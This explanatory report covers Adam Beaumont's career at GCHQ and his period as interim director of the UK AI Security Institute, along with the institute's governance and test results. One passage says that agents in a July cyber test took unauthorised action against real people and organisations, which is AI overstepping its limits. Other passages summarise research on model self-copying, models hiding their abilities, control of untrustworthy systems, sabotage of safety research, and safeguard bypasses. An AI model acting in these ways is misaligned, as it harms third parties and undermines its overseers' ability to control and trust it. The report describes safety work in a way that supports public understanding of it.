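# Adam Beaumont: career at GCHQ and as interim director of the UK AI Security Institute

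## GCHQ, the AI Security Institute and Beaumont's career before September 2025

Adam Beaumont is a British national security official who served as chief AI officer at GCHQ (Government Communications Headquarters), the UK's signals intelligence and cyber agency. In September 2025 he became interim director of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the government research body that tests advanced AI systems. By August 2026 he was returning to a previous position at GCHQ, according to UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026).

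### GCHQ

GCHQ gathers intelligence from communications and other electronic signals and helps defend British networks against attack. Its headquarters are in Cheltenham, and it has other offices in London and Manchester. Under the Intelligence Services Act 1994, its purposes are to protect national security and the country's economic wellbeing, and to prevent and detect serious crime. The National Security Council, which the prime minister chairs, and the Joint Intelligence Committee set its priorities.

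GCHQ's 2021 paper on the ethics of AI, *Pioneering a New National Security*, divides the agency's work into five areas: counter-terrorism, cyber security, threats from hostile states, serious crime, and support for military operations. GCHQ works on counter-terrorism with the domestic security service MI5, the Secret Intelligence Service, the police and the armed forces. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), a part of GCHQ that advises businesses and the public, is responsible for cyber security.

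GCHQ can act on an interception warrant only after a secretary of state has authorised it and an independent judicial commissioner has approved it. The interception must also be necessary on limited legal grounds and proportionate to its aim. Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee oversees the agency's operations, policy and spending, and the Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office oversees its use of intrusive powers.

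### The AI Security Institute

AISI is a much younger and more public body than GCHQ. It grew out of the Foundation Model Taskforce, which operated from April 2023, according to the OECD. The government later renamed this the Frontier AI Taskforce. Michelle Donelan, then the technology secretary, told a House of Lords committee that the prime minister had announced the taskforce's more permanent successor on 26 October 2023 (Donelan, 2023, *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update*). The AI Safety Institute, as the government first called it, launched on 2 November, during the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The launch put the taskforce "on a permanent footing", according to the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*.

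Its parent was the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which ministers abolished in July 2026. DSIT's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) gave the new body three functions: to evaluate advanced AI systems, to carry out basic research on AI safety, and to pass information between governments, companies, academics and the public. An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or how it behaves. The first evaluations were to cover four subjects:

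- capabilities that could help someone misuse a model, for example in cybercrime or in work on chemical and biological weapons
- effects on society, including discrimination and damage to trust in institutions
- the strength of a system's safeguards
- loss of control, for example through a model that deceives its operators or copies itself

Companies can test their own models, but DSIT argued that only governments could run tests that bear on national security, because those tests require very sensitive knowledge. The institute therefore had a use for people from the security agencies from the beginning, well before it changed its name.

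On 14 February 2025, Peter Kyle, Donelan's Labour successor, announced at the Munich Security Conference that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. The new name was meant to reflect a focus on serious risks with security implications: chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* also announced a criminal misuse team, which would work with the Home Office. Kyle said that the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, the technology investor Ian Hogarth, said that its focus had been on security from the start.

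Some of the institute's scope did narrow, at least on paper. In 2023 DSIT had listed biased outputs and systemic discrimination among the things to evaluate, but in 2025 ministers said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Ten days after the Munich speech, Kyle (2025) explained the decision in a letter to Chi Onwurah, who chaired the House of Commons science and technology committee. He wrote that other DSIT programmes were dealing with bias, and that the capabilities most relevant to national security had shown a clear upward trend over the previous 18 months. He repeated an older concern that danger might come from AI models themselves as well as from people misusing them. He also named the NCSC among the bodies whose expertise the institute would build on, so AISI had a working link to part of GCHQ more than six months before Beaumont arrived.

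The AI Security Institute says its main tasks are testing leading AI systems before their public release, informing policymakers in the UK and allied governments, and advancing research into solutions. Its research includes work on cyber misuse, safeguards against misuse, alignment (whether systems behave as their makers intend) and the control of systems that do not. It has more than 100 technical staff and can award over £15 million in grants to outside researchers.

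DSIT (2025) put the institute's budget at £66 million for the financial year 2025/26 and £240 million over the following four years, or £60 million a year, to maintain current operations. AISI's website gives £66 million "per financial year", which matches only the first year of DSIT's plan.

AISI has no regulatory power. DSIT wrote in 2023 that the institute was not a regulator, would not certify any system as safe, and would not be responsible for decisions to release a model. In October 2025, a few weeks into Beaumont's term, a member of the House of Lords asked whether the government would give the institute binding regulatory functions. The minister, Baroness Lloyd of Effra, replied that existing regulators should regulate most AI systems at the point of use (Parallel Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025).

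AISI relies on companies agreeing to show it unreleased models. It cannot compel them to do so, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November, lists the lack of statutory powers for model access among the gaps in British AI policy. In October 2026 the government proposed a new clause for the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would give it broad discretion to inspect AI companies and test their products, according to Smith (2026) in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*. Beaumont had left AISI by then, so the institute relied on voluntary access throughout his time in charge.

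### The recorded career

Nearly everything public about Beaumont's earlier career comes from the short biography on the UK government's *Interim Director* page and from *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director*, the article in which the AI policy publication Transformer broke the news of his appointment in October 2025. The profile on the OECD's website, *Adam Beaumont*, repeats the government's text and adds no dates.

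Transformer took its earliest date from Beaumont's LinkedIn page, which lists government roles since 2007. Beaumont therefore had about 18 years of government work before AISI, but the only post from that period identified in public sources is chief AI officer at GCHQ. These sources do not establish that Beaumont spent the whole period at the agency.

The government's biography also credits Beaumont with leading "a cutting-edge AI research lab", building public-private partnerships on security problems, "crisis leadership during major terrorist incidents", and advising on security and defence policy in Whitehall and Washington. It gives no dates or employers for this work. Given GCHQ's part in counter-terrorism, a senior official there could well have led the agency's response to an attack, but the government has not identified the incidents or described Beaumont's role in them. Beaumont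 could have given the advice in Washington during a posting to the United States or over a series of visits.

AISI gave Transformer much the same list when the publication asked about the appointment. Their agreement is weak confirmation, because both versions come from Beaumont's employer and no colleague, official inquiry or document from the time has publicly provided the details.

Transformer is also the only source for Beaumont's policy fellowship at Cambridge University's Centre for Science and Policy, which began in August 2025, the month before the move to AISI. The subject of the fellowship is not public, and it is unclear whether Beaumont held it alongside the GCHQ post.

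### Chief AI officer

A chief AI officer is generally the senior official responsible for how an organisation uses AI and handles the risks. In its biography of Beaumont, the government describes a specialism in "managing AI risks and opportunities". It credits him with overseeing "strategic initiatives" to understand AI threats, enhance security and accelerate responsible adoption of AI "across the community", but names none of them. The biography does not define "the community", which probably means the intelligence community of GCHQ, MI5 and the Secret Intelligence Service. If so, his work reached beyond GCHQ.

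*Pioneering a New National Security*, a GCHQ paper, gives some idea of what such work involved. GCHQ published it on 25 February 2021, according to Northumbria University. The agency argued that analysts needed AI to sift the world's data, which was almost doubling every two years. Its proposed uses included spotting malicious software from patterns of network activity, tracing the payments behind human trafficking, finding child abusers who hide behind several accounts, and detecting fake social media accounts run by foreign states.

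GCHQ committed mainly to what it called augmented intelligence, in which software would collect information and flag what seemed significant, and a human analyst would decide what to do. The agency judged that AI was not yet sophisticated enough to make independent decisions from predictions about people. It made an exception for cyber defence, where a system might have to block an attack before anyone could approve the response.

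In the paper, GCHQ also applied its existing legal tests to AI. Staff had to assess whether any intrusion into privacy was necessary and proportionate both when they considered using operational data to train or test a model and when they ran the model on operational datasets. The Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office could audit those assessments. For models whose reasoning nobody can fully inspect, GCHQ promised to test reliability and said that a conclusion about an individual should be only part of the evidence an analyst considers. GCHQ was still preparing an internal code of practice, staff training and a procedure for escalating novel or difficult uses, so the paper is good evidence of its intentions in 2021 but poor evidence of its later practice.

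The 2021 paper is also dated. In it, GCHQ wrote that AI could handle only "very limited, tightly-defined problems" and that general intelligence remained science fiction. In May 2026 its director, Anne Keast-Butler, called AI an "unstoppable force" and said that the agency was developing an AI-powered cyber shield, according to CyberScoop's *UK spy chief labels AI 'unstoppable force'*. Beaumont was chief AI officer for part of the time between these statements. The three aims in the biography closely match the paper's concerns, but no public evidence shows that he helped write it or carry it out.

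### What is missing

It is not known when Beaumont became GCHQ's chief AI officer. Hersey (2025), in *UK AI Security Institute appoints intelligence agency official as director*, reported that Beaumont joined AISI from that role, which suggests that Beaumont held it until about September 2025. GCHQ's 2021 paper mentions an ethics counsellor, a post dating from 2014, but no chief AI officer. The post may not have existed yet, or the agency may have had no reason to mention it. There is no public record of whom Beaumont reported to. Nor is there one of a predecessor, so it is unclear whether Beaumont was the first to hold the title.

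None of these accounts names the research lab, so any identification would be a guess. One possibility is an "industry-facing AI Lab" that, according to GCHQ's 2021 paper, built prototypes to find out how AI could serve the agency's mission. Another is the Laboratory for AI Security Research (LASR), a partnership of the government, the innovation company Plexal, the Alan Turing Institute, Oxford University and Queen's University Belfast. GCHQ is a strategic partner of LASR, according to Plexal's *Director GCHQ joins LASR roundtable on resilience and commercial potential* (2025). Neither GCHQ's paper nor Plexal's article mentions Beaumont, and the official biography does not place the lab inside GCHQ.

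Such gaps are normal for an intelligence career. Transformer wrote that Beaumont, like many people who have worked in intelligence, has little online presence. GCHQ says its adversaries work in secret, so its own teams often have to do the same. A detailed public CV could show an adversary which problems the agency was working on, and when. The Official Secrets Act 1989 also makes it an offence for current and former members of the intelligence services to disclose, without authority, information about intelligence that they obtained through their work.

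GCHQ lets some officials speak publicly. For *GCHQ's real agent "Q"*, Dunn (2019) interviewed Ian Levy, who had then worked at GCHQ for almost 19 years and talked freely about a childhood computer, a mathematics degree at Warwick and the choice between academia and the civil service. No comparable interview with Beaumont from the GCHQ years has been found, and the official biography omits even basic facts such as education.

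Because so little information is available about Beaumont, a search for his name easily turns up another Adam Beaumont, who founded the Leeds telecommunications company aql. The University of Leeds' *School of Computing welcomes Visiting Professor* describes the aql founder as an expert in cyber security, and this shared field makes confusion more likely. No source connects the two men, and the aql founder's businesses, data centres and university posts are not part of the GCHQ official's career.

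## Appointment as interim director and the chain of command

Beaumont took over from Oliver (Ollie) Ilott, AISI's founding director. Ilott was promoted to interim director general for AI at DSIT in August 2025, according to DSIT's *Interim Director General, Artificial Intelligence*. His background was in central government, where he had worked on Brexit, on the Cabinet Office's COVID taskforce, and in No 10 as deputy principal private secretary to the prime minister. Beaumont, who joined AISI in September, came from national security.

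### Dates and manner of the appointment

Beaumont had been in the job for some weeks when Transformer first reported his appointment in October. AISI confirmed it after the publication asked, and Beaumont gave a short statement on the institute's future. The government had publicised another move more quickly that summer, issuing a press release on 15 August announcing that Jade Leung, AISI's chief technology officer, had become the prime minister's AI adviser.

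Transformer's article is undated, but other evidence places it in the week ending Friday 24 October 2025. Transformer's newsletter *The AI midterms have already begun* listed it among that week's stories and also covered OpenAI's launch of its Atlas browser on 21 October. Hersey, who read the appointment as a step towards security and defence, published on the afternoon of 24 October. Transformer wrote that Beaumont had "joined last month", meaning September. Beaumont (2025) wrote in *Our 2025 year in review*, a December post on AISI's website, that he had joined "only a few months ago", which is consistent with a September start.

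Beaumont's exact start date is not known. Ilott moved in August and he arrived in September, so AISI may have been without a director for a few days to two months. No source names a stand-in.

It is also not known how the government chose Beaumont, or for how long. AISI recruited his long-term successor by open competition. Its June 2026 advert, *Director AISI*, asked for a CV and a written statement, and listed an informal talk, a take-home task, an exercise with staff and a panel interview for shortlisted applicants. It also said the new director was expected to stay for at least three years. No such advert for the 2025 vacancy has come to light. Beaumont may have been on loan from GCHQ, which would explain both the interim title and his return there in 2026. AISI accepted civil servants on loan for at least one other post, according to its advert *Strategy Lead*. But a loan is only a guess,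 because nobody has published the terms of Beaumont's move.

AISI was inconsistent about Beaumont's title. It used "Interim Director" in its list of leaders (the AI Security Institute's *About*), and the UK government used the same title in its official biography of him. AISI used "Director" in the December post and in two job adverts from the first months of 2026, the AI Security Institute's *Deputy Director Research Unit (Artificial Intelligence)* and the AI Safety Institute's *Deputy Director, Talent & Operations*. The OECD used both titles on one page.

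The talent and operations advert probably used "Director" as shorthand. It also used the institute's old name a year after ministers had changed it, so its wording is a poor guide to anyone's formal status. There is no sign that the government ever made Beaumont's appointment permanent. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) still called him interim director on 26 May 2026, and AISI advertised for a permanent director a few days later.

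### The reporting line under DSIT

Four people stood above Beaumont in DSIT until its abolition in July 2026:

- Oliver Ilott, the director general for AI
- Emran Mian, the permanent secretary, who was DSIT's most senior civil servant; the government announced his appointment on 30 June 2025
- Kanishka Narayan, the junior minister for AI, who took office on 7 September 2025 with AISI among his responsibilities
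- Liz Kendall, the secretary of state, who replaced Peter Kyle in the same reshuffle

When Beaumont arrived, none of the four had been in post for more than about three months.

There is strong evidence that Beaumont reported to Ilott, although no source states it outright. DSIT listed only two areas under Ilott's post, AI opportunities and AISI. When DSIT advertised the post on a permanent basis in early 2026, Mian wrote that the role "oversees" AISI in the candidate pack, *Director General for Emerging Technology and Artificial Intelligence*. In June 2026, London Tech Week's conference biography, *Ollie Ilot* [sic], also described Ilott as having "oversight of the AI Security Institute".

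The best evidence of whom Beaumont reported to is the June 2026 advert for their successor. In it, AISI offered shortlisted candidates a conversation with the "vacancy holder", normally the manager of the vacant post, and gave the email address of the director general's office. AISI had used the same term for Beaumont when it advertised for a deputy director of its Research Unit. Beaumont therefore very probably reported to their own predecessor, Ilott, who knew the institute well and had made many of the decisions Beaumont inherited. How closely Ilott supervised AISI after leaving it is not known.

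For at least the first half of this period, an interim director answered to an interim director general. In February, Dunton (2026) reported in *DSIT offers £174k for AI and emerging tech DG* that DSIT was looking for a permanent director general, with a deadline of 22 March. Besides AI, the job covered quantum computing, semiconductors, robotics and online safety, with a team of 500. AISI gave its own staff as around 250 that spring and approximately 200 in June, so it would have made up a large part of the team if DSIT counted it in the 500. By June AISI was calling Ilott "DG Emerging Technology and AI", without "interim", but London Tech Week used the title both with and without it. It is unclear whether Ilott had been given the permanent job by then.

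AISI also dealt with ministers directly. Its strategy team, which had nine people in spring 2026, worked with ministers' private offices and prepared advice and briefings for them. The team had recently worked on reforms to the Computer Misuse Act, the main British law against hacking, and to the rules on testing for explicit material. AISI told applicants that it also had "direct lines to No. 10".

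### The director, the chair and the advisory board

The director ran AISI as an official inside DSIT's hierarchy. The chair, Ian Hogarth, was an outside appointee with other work.

AISI's fullest account of the director's job is the June 2026 advert. The director was to lead on policy, national security and operations, which included advising ministers, setting the institute's international strategy, dealing with the national security community and AI developers, and taking responsibility for governance, security and public money. AISI wrote this description for Beaumont's successor, so it may not fully match Beaumont's duties. According to adverts from earlier in 2026, Beaumont chaired the panels that selected two deputy directors, one for the Research Unit and one for the team that handled recruitment, finance, premises and information security.

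Hogarth had chaired the institute and its forerunner since June 2023. DSIT treated him much like a board member of a public body, and required him to declare interests that might conflict with the role. According to DSIT's *Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests* (2025), he remained a general partner at the investment firm Plural and chair of the company Phasecraft. His agreement with the permanent secretary had three main conditions:

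- He would hold no investments directly related to the institute's work. He sold his shares in Anthropic, Conjecture and Lakera, and arranged to make no personal gain from his stake in Stability AI.
- He would take no part in procurement decisions involving companies in which he had a financial interest.
- He would not share non-public information from the role with outside interests.

In February 2025, DSIT said Hogarth's term as chair would end on 9 December 2025, a date about three months after Beaumont started. AISI's website still named Hogarth as chair after the institute published its *Frontier AI Trends Report* later that December, so the government presumably extended his term, but the length of the extension is not known.

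The chair's powers are harder to establish because no terms of reference for the post have been found. The procurement condition implies that Hogarth could otherwise take part in such decisions. He also spoke for the institute in public. *AI Safety Institute*, a progress report published under his own name in February 2024, announced two of the institute's most senior scientific hires (Hogarth, 2024). But AISI did not mention the chair as a manager or selection panel member in its 2026 adverts for the director and the two deputies. Hogarth probably helped to set direction, recruit and represent the institute, while the director managed it. It is not known whether Beaumont had to follow the chair's advice.

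AISI also had an advisory board, which it described as made up of leaders in national security and machine learning, such as the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The board dates from AISI's forerunner, the 2023 taskforce. Computer Weekly reported at the time that the board's new members included Bengio, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, the deputy national security adviser Matt Collins and Anne Keast-Butler, the director of GCHQ. Keast-Butler was therefore an adviser to the taskforce two years before Beaumont moved from GCHQ to AISI. It is unclear whether she was still on the board in 2025 or had any part in his appointment. No source describes the board as having any power over the director.

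### The senior scientists

AISI's research leaders were already in place when Beaumont took over. Geoffrey Irving, the chief scientist, had led the Scalable Alignment Team at Google DeepMind and started work at AISI in April 2024 as a research director. Chris Summerfield, a professor of cognitive neuroscience at Oxford, also joined as a research director in 2024 to lead work on AI's effects on society.

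Irving's job was largely advisory. He recalled in *Reflections on AISI* that he at first spent about 80% of his technical advising time on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. By the end, he spent about 80% of it advising most of the institute's research teams, with a focus on catastrophic risk, and the rest on alignment. He also advised on policy, and had checked the technical wording of the commitments AI companies made at the Seoul summit in 2024.

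Irving wrote the piece to announce that he would soon leave AISI to start a non-profit for alignment research, while remaining an adviser. He mentioned the institute's results on Anthropic's Mythos model, so he wrote it in spring 2026 at the earliest. AISI was therefore losing its chief scientist at about the time it began looking for a new director. Irving did not connect his departure with Beaumont, and described AISI as his favourite job to date.

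Irving and Summerfield shared the running of the research organisation with two deputy directors. The deputies oversaw the Research Unit's staff of around 120 researchers, engineers and programme managers, and worked with the research directors and team leads. One deputy was responsible for half the teams, including those on chemical and biological risks, human influence and the science of evaluations. Beaumont was the vacancy holder for that post, so the research staff probably reported up to the director, although others had the scientific expertise.

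### Jade Leung's two roles

Leung, the chief technology officer, led the governance team at OpenAI before joining AISI. She seems to have run the institute jointly with Beaumont. AISI wrote that the deputy director for talent and operations would report to "AISI Director / CTO", and it scheduled final interviews for the Research Unit post with both of them. The sources do not state whether Leung was formally Beaumont's subordinate or his equal. In June 2026 AISI formalised joint leadership by advertising for a director and a chief research officer as "equal co-leaders". The salary was £230,000 to £240,000 for the chief research officer and a maximum of £162,500 for the director, according to the AI Security Institute's *Chief Research Officer*.

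Leung's second job was outside this hierarchy. She succeeded Matt Clifford as the prime minister's AI adviser after he left at the end of July 2025, according to Markson (2025), in *PM picks former OpenAI exec as new AI adviser*. As adviser, she reported directly to the prime minister, then Keir Starmer, and to the secretary of state, according to the government's *Appointment of Jade Leung as the Prime Minister's AI adviser* (2025). She could therefore advise the prime minister without going through Beaumont, Ilott or Mian. She divided her time between No 10 and AISI, but the government did not say how she would split it or to whom she would answer for her work at AISI.

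The arrangement helped Beaumont because a close colleague advised the prime minister. AISI listed the chance to work with the prime minister's AI adviser as one of the attractions of its jobs. The drawback was that the institute had only part of its chief technology officer's time.

The two roles could also conflict. As adviser, Leung was to help the country benefit from AI as well as prepare for its effects, while AISI dealt mainly with risk. If the institute's findings had supported a policy that might slow growth, Leung would have had to weigh the risk against the growth, and the prime minister might have heard her view before Beaumont's. There is no public report of such a disagreement. Beaumont had no evident say in the arrangement, which Starmer's government announced the month before he joined.

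## The institute's work and Beaumont's public statements, autumn 2025 to July 2026

Journalists read Beaumont's appointment as a sign of where AISI was heading. Hersey, writing for the regulatory news service MLex, called it a step towards security and defence "and away from safety", in line with changes at similar institutes in other countries. Transformer thought the appointment would cement the focus on national security that AISI already had, and would probably strengthen its partnerships with the intelligence agencies. At that stage, journalists had little except Beaumont's background to judge him on.

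### The debate over safety and security

"Safety" usually means preventing harm of any kind, including harm from faulty technology, while "security" implies an adversary, as the Center for AI Policy's *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025) explains. A chatbot that gives dangerous medical advice is a safety problem, and a terrorist who uses one to make a weapon is a security problem. Loss of control is harder to classify because it needs no human attacker, but a system that deceives its operators behaves somewhat like an adversary.

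The argument began in February 2025, when ministers renamed the institute. Michael Birtwhistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that works on the social effects of data and AI, said the government seemed to be turning from safety to national security. He accepted that national security mattered, but feared that the renamed institute would neglect AI's effects on inequality, jobs and the environment. Say's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute* quotes him as "deeply concerned" that ministers had removed bias from its scope.

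AI Now, an American research institute often critical of the AI industry, had a different objection. Its chief AI scientist, Khlaaf (2025), worried about the armed forces and security agencies using frontier AI themselves, because the models have security flaws and an adversary might extract sensitive data from them. Khlaaf warned that superficial testing could lead to these systems being approved before they were ready, and wanted evaluators to be insulated from partnerships with industry.

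Hogarth's statement that the institute had focused on security from the start was part of the government's announcement, so he was not answering these critics directly. The statement also did not mention discrimination, one of the institute's original subjects.

### Tests of frontier models

AISI published its first public survey of its test results on 18 December 2025, about three months after Beaumont arrived. It covered two years of work on more than 30 AI systems, so most of the testing predated him. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* includes these results:

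- In cyber security, models completed apprentice-level tasks about half the time, up from just over 10% in early 2024. In 2025 AISI tested the first model that could complete expert-level tasks, which typically require more than ten years of experience.
- In software engineering, models completed more than 40% of tasks that would take a human expert an hour. In late 2023 they had completed fewer than 5%.
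- In biology, models scored up to 60% higher than people with PhDs on open-ended questions. Non-experts who used AI models had 4.7 times the odds of writing workable laboratory instructions for recovering a virus, compared with non-experts who had only the internet.
- AISI found ways round the safeguards of every system it tested, but some had become much harder to break. One model took about 40 times as much expert effort as another released six months earlier.
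- On tests of the skills a model would need to copy itself, success rates rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025. Models could sometimes hide their abilities when testers told them to. AISI had no evidence of a model doing this, or trying to copy itself, of its own accord.

These were controlled tests, and AISI did not present them as a forecast or a measure of real-world harm. It also thought its methods might underestimate what the models could do.

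AISI had estimated that the length of the cyber tasks models could complete, measured by the time a human expert would need, was doubling about every eight months. By February 2026 it had cut that figure to 4.7 months, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. At the new rate, task length would grow almost sixfold in a year instead of nearly threefold. Two models that AISI tested that spring, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, exceeded even this faster trend.

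Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but did not release it to the public, for fear that it could find and exploit flaws in networks around the world. AISI was the only government organisation outside the United States with access for safety testing, according to a New York Times article reprinted in The Star. AISI published its findings six days after the announcement.

AISI had tested Mythos Preview in two ways. One was a set of capture-the-flag challenges, in which the model has to break into a system to retrieve hidden data. It succeeded in 73% of the expert-level challenges, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end*. The other was a cyber range, a simulated company network on which the model had to carry out a 32-step attack, from initial reconnaissance to complete takeover. AISI estimated that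 a skilled professional would need 20 hours to do this. Mythos Preview was the first model to take over the whole network, succeeding in three of ten attempts.

The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* called the model "a step up over previous frontier models". But the simulated network it was tested on had no active defenders or security monitoring, so the test did not establish that Mythos Preview could break into a well-defended company.

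A few weeks later, GPT-5.5 became the second model to complete one of AISI's simulated attacks. In May, AISI tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which took over the company network in six of ten attempts. Shah (2026) reported in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that it also completed the institute's other range, Cooling Tower, in three of ten attempts. No model had completed that range before.

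AISI also worked with the NCSC, GCHQ's cyber security centre. In spring 2026 it shared work with the NCSC on how defenders could use advanced AI to stay ahead of attackers, according to the institute's *Updates on AISI's work*. The two had already collaborated on a post about reporting flaws in AI safeguards, which AISI published on 2 September 2025. Work on the post must have begun before Beaumont could have had much influence on it.

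Transformer's prediction about the intelligence agencies is hard to check. The partnership with the NCSC continued, but public sources do not establish that it grew because of Beaumont. AISI shares much of its research only with certain government agencies and companies. Any closer work with GCHQ or MI5 might well be secret.

### Alignment and effects on society

AISI continued safety research under Beaumont. Its largest public commitment to the subject was the Alignment Project, which funds outside research on alignment. AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* announced grants to 60 projects and a total fund of £27 million on 19 February 2026. The projects came from eight countries, and OpenAI contributed £5.6 million of the fund, according to Government Technology's *OpenAI and Microsoft join AI Alignment project*.

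AISI announced the project in summer 2025, before Beaumont became interim director. The government's grant listing, *The Alignment Project*, gave the fund's original size as £15 million. The fund grew by £12 million, and the institute announced the first awards during Beaumont's term. AISI planned a second round for summer 2026 but later closed applications, and it now considers a similar programme unlikely in 2026, according to the AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project*. It still expects to offer other academic grants.

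In October 2025, AISI researchers released ControlArena, a software library for experiments on keeping untrustworthy AI systems under control. In November they described tests of whether three Claude models behaved as intended, and in April 2026 they reported on whether models would sabotage AI safety research. A May report examined whether AI systems would become harder to oversee. According to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence*, a minister told Parliament that AISI was studying abilities that could help a model evade human control and models' tendency to misbehave.

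This record contradicts the idea that AISI moved away from safety, at least if safety includes loss of control. Birtwhistle's criticism has more support, since none of the posts that AISI listed between September 2025 and mid-July 2026 is mainly about discrimination or AI's environmental effects. But the institute did study subjects other than weapons and hacking, including chatbots' tendency to flatter users and their use as a source of political information. It also ran a pilot study with the government's Future of Work Unit on whether AI made workers more productive, and reported that over a third of people in the UK had used AI for emotional support or social interaction.

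### Agreements with companies and other governments

AISI announced several new partnerships while Beaumont was in charge:

- Google DeepMind, on 11 December 2025: a research agreement that provided for shared data and joint publications. Its subjects included monitoring the written reasoning of AI models, their social and emotional effects on users, and their effects on the economy.
- Microsoft, on 5 May 2026: work on testing high-risk capabilities and safeguards, and on society's resilience to AI.
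- Australia, on 25 May 2026: an agreement with the Australian AI Safety Institute to collaborate on evaluation methods and share research.
- Germany, on 30 June 2026: a joint statement by the two countries on making advanced AI safe and secure.

AISI called the agreements with Google DeepMind and Australia a deepening of existing partnerships. It was also working with Anthropic and OpenAI on the security of their models before Beaumont arrived, or by his first days at the latest. It reached its first agreement with its American counterpart in April 2024. In September 2025 the British and American governments promised to advance that partnership, and Transformer wrote that managing it would be one of Beaumont's more delicate tasks.

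Khlaaf demanded that evaluators be independent of industry, but AISI made agreements with AI companies, partly because it depended on them for access. According to The New York Times, the institute's red team, which simulates attacks on AI systems, broke through the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours. The team tells the companies about such weaknesses, and they try to fix them and then reply. AISI was willing to publish that it had found flaws in every system. No source reports that it softened any findings to keep companies cooperative, but outsiders cannot tell whether it did.

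Sources rarely credit Beaumont personally with this work. The government's press release on the December results, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* (2025), quoted Narayan and Leung but not Beaumont. As director he presumably approved major publications and agreements, but no public account describes him starting a project, stopping one or negotiating access to a model.

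### Beaumont's statements from October 2025 to February 2026

Beaumont's first known public statement on AI risk was one AISI gave to Transformer in October 2025. He wanted the institute to become "a lasting authority on AI security" that would anticipate threats and help the UK and its partners for decades. He said nobody yet knew exactly what AI would look like in 10, 20 or 30 years, and argued that government should admit this, "resist false certainty" and gather evidence so that it could act in proportion to the risk.

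This was a cautious position, but evidence about a fast-moving technology can arrive too late to be useful, so a government sometimes has to act before it is sure. Beaumont did not explain how much evidence would justify action, or what should happen in the meantime.

His longest piece of public writing is the review of 2025 that he published on AISI's website on 22 December. He listed ten achievements, several from before his arrival. They included a test of models' ability to copy themselves, a study with Anthropic of how attackers could corrupt a model's training data, and exercises to prepare officials for future AI capabilities. An exercise with the security company Grey Swan had found 62,000 vulnerabilities in AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own.

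In the review, Beaumont mostly celebrates his colleagues' work and says little about his own view of the dangers. He described AI as advancing "extraordinarily fast" and repeated his October point about evidence and proportion. He also praised the institute's "clearer, more focused remit", which he linked to its new name. Kyle had insisted when he announced the name that the work would not change, but Beaumont seems to have thought that something had changed for the better.

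He said more on 20 February 2026 at the India AI Impact Summit, on a panel about the International AI Safety Report. Bengio chaired the report, a scientific assessment, and AISI provided its secretariat. Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level Insights from Digital Ministers Of* (2026) includes a rough transcript, which is reliable enough for the gist of his remarks but not always for their exact wording.

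When the moderator asked which risks stood out, Beaumont mentioned biological and cyber capabilities, and connected the choice to his background in national security. He was watching cyber security most closely because models had improved so quickly, "even in the last few weeks and months". He said AI could already help with many stages of an attack but could not yet run a whole one by itself. He was mainly concerned about what would happen when these skills were combined with greater autonomy.

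He then explained how AISI was adapting its tests. Models often do better when they can use more computing power, so a test with a low limit can make them look weaker than they are. The institute was using cyber ranges as well as capture-the-flag challenges, because a range requires a model to carry out a long attack rather than solve a single puzzle. That week AISI had published an automated method for breaking the safeguards of the best-defended models. Beaumont said the institute wanted to disclose such methods responsibly and draw more people into the field.

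Beaumont favoured having a mixture of governments, companies, researchers and civil society do the testing, and hoped to see many more independent evaluators. He thought individuals had responsibilities too. He had noticed people handing over their passwords and keys to AI agents for convenience, which reminded him of the early days of cyber security. He suggested joint funding programmes and regulatory sandboxes, in which companies and officials try out a product or rule on a small scale, but thought it was too early to settle on one approach.

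### Cyber-attacks and imitation of people

By Beaumont's next known talk, an AI model had done what he had described in February as still out of reach. He spoke in London at the annual showcase of the Centre for Emerging Technology and Security, part of the Alan Turing Institute. The talk must have taken place in late April 2026 or later, because he mentioned that AISI had tested a second model weeks after Mythos Preview.

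Beaumont described the 32-step attack and stressed that the model had done more than answer questions about hacking. "It was a system that hacked," he said, according to Computer Weekly's *Cyber experts take an optimistic view of AI-powered hacking*. He added that nobody fully knew how to make such systems act as intended, or how to guarantee that people would keep meaningful control of them as they improved. "The uncertainty is real and the discomfort is appropriate," he said. He presented the test as a starting point for decisions by government, industry and researchers based on what AI systems can actually do.

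This is Beaumont's clearest known statement on loss of control, which is a safety concern by almost any definition, although Hersey had read his appointment as a move away from safety. Beaumont's background influenced which risk he watched most closely, but he described cyber security and loss of control as parts of the same problem. In July, agents in one of AISI's cyber tests took unauthorised action against real people and organisations.

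The New York Times interviewed Beaumont for the article that The Star reprinted in May 2026. The reporter paraphrased him as saying that a major fear was AI's mimicry of human behaviour. The only words the paper quoted from him were "A lot of people in this building are looking at each of those things", which suggests that he had listed several fears.

The reporter did not give Beaumont's reasons, but went straight on to an AISI study of persuasion. The worry is presumably that people will trust and confide in a machine that talks like a person, and that someone could use that trust to influence them. The study, published in *Science* on 4 December 2025, used experiments with more than 76,000 participants to find out what makes conversational AI more or less persuasive. Its main result, as the New York Times summarised it, was that chatbots can swing people's political opinions.

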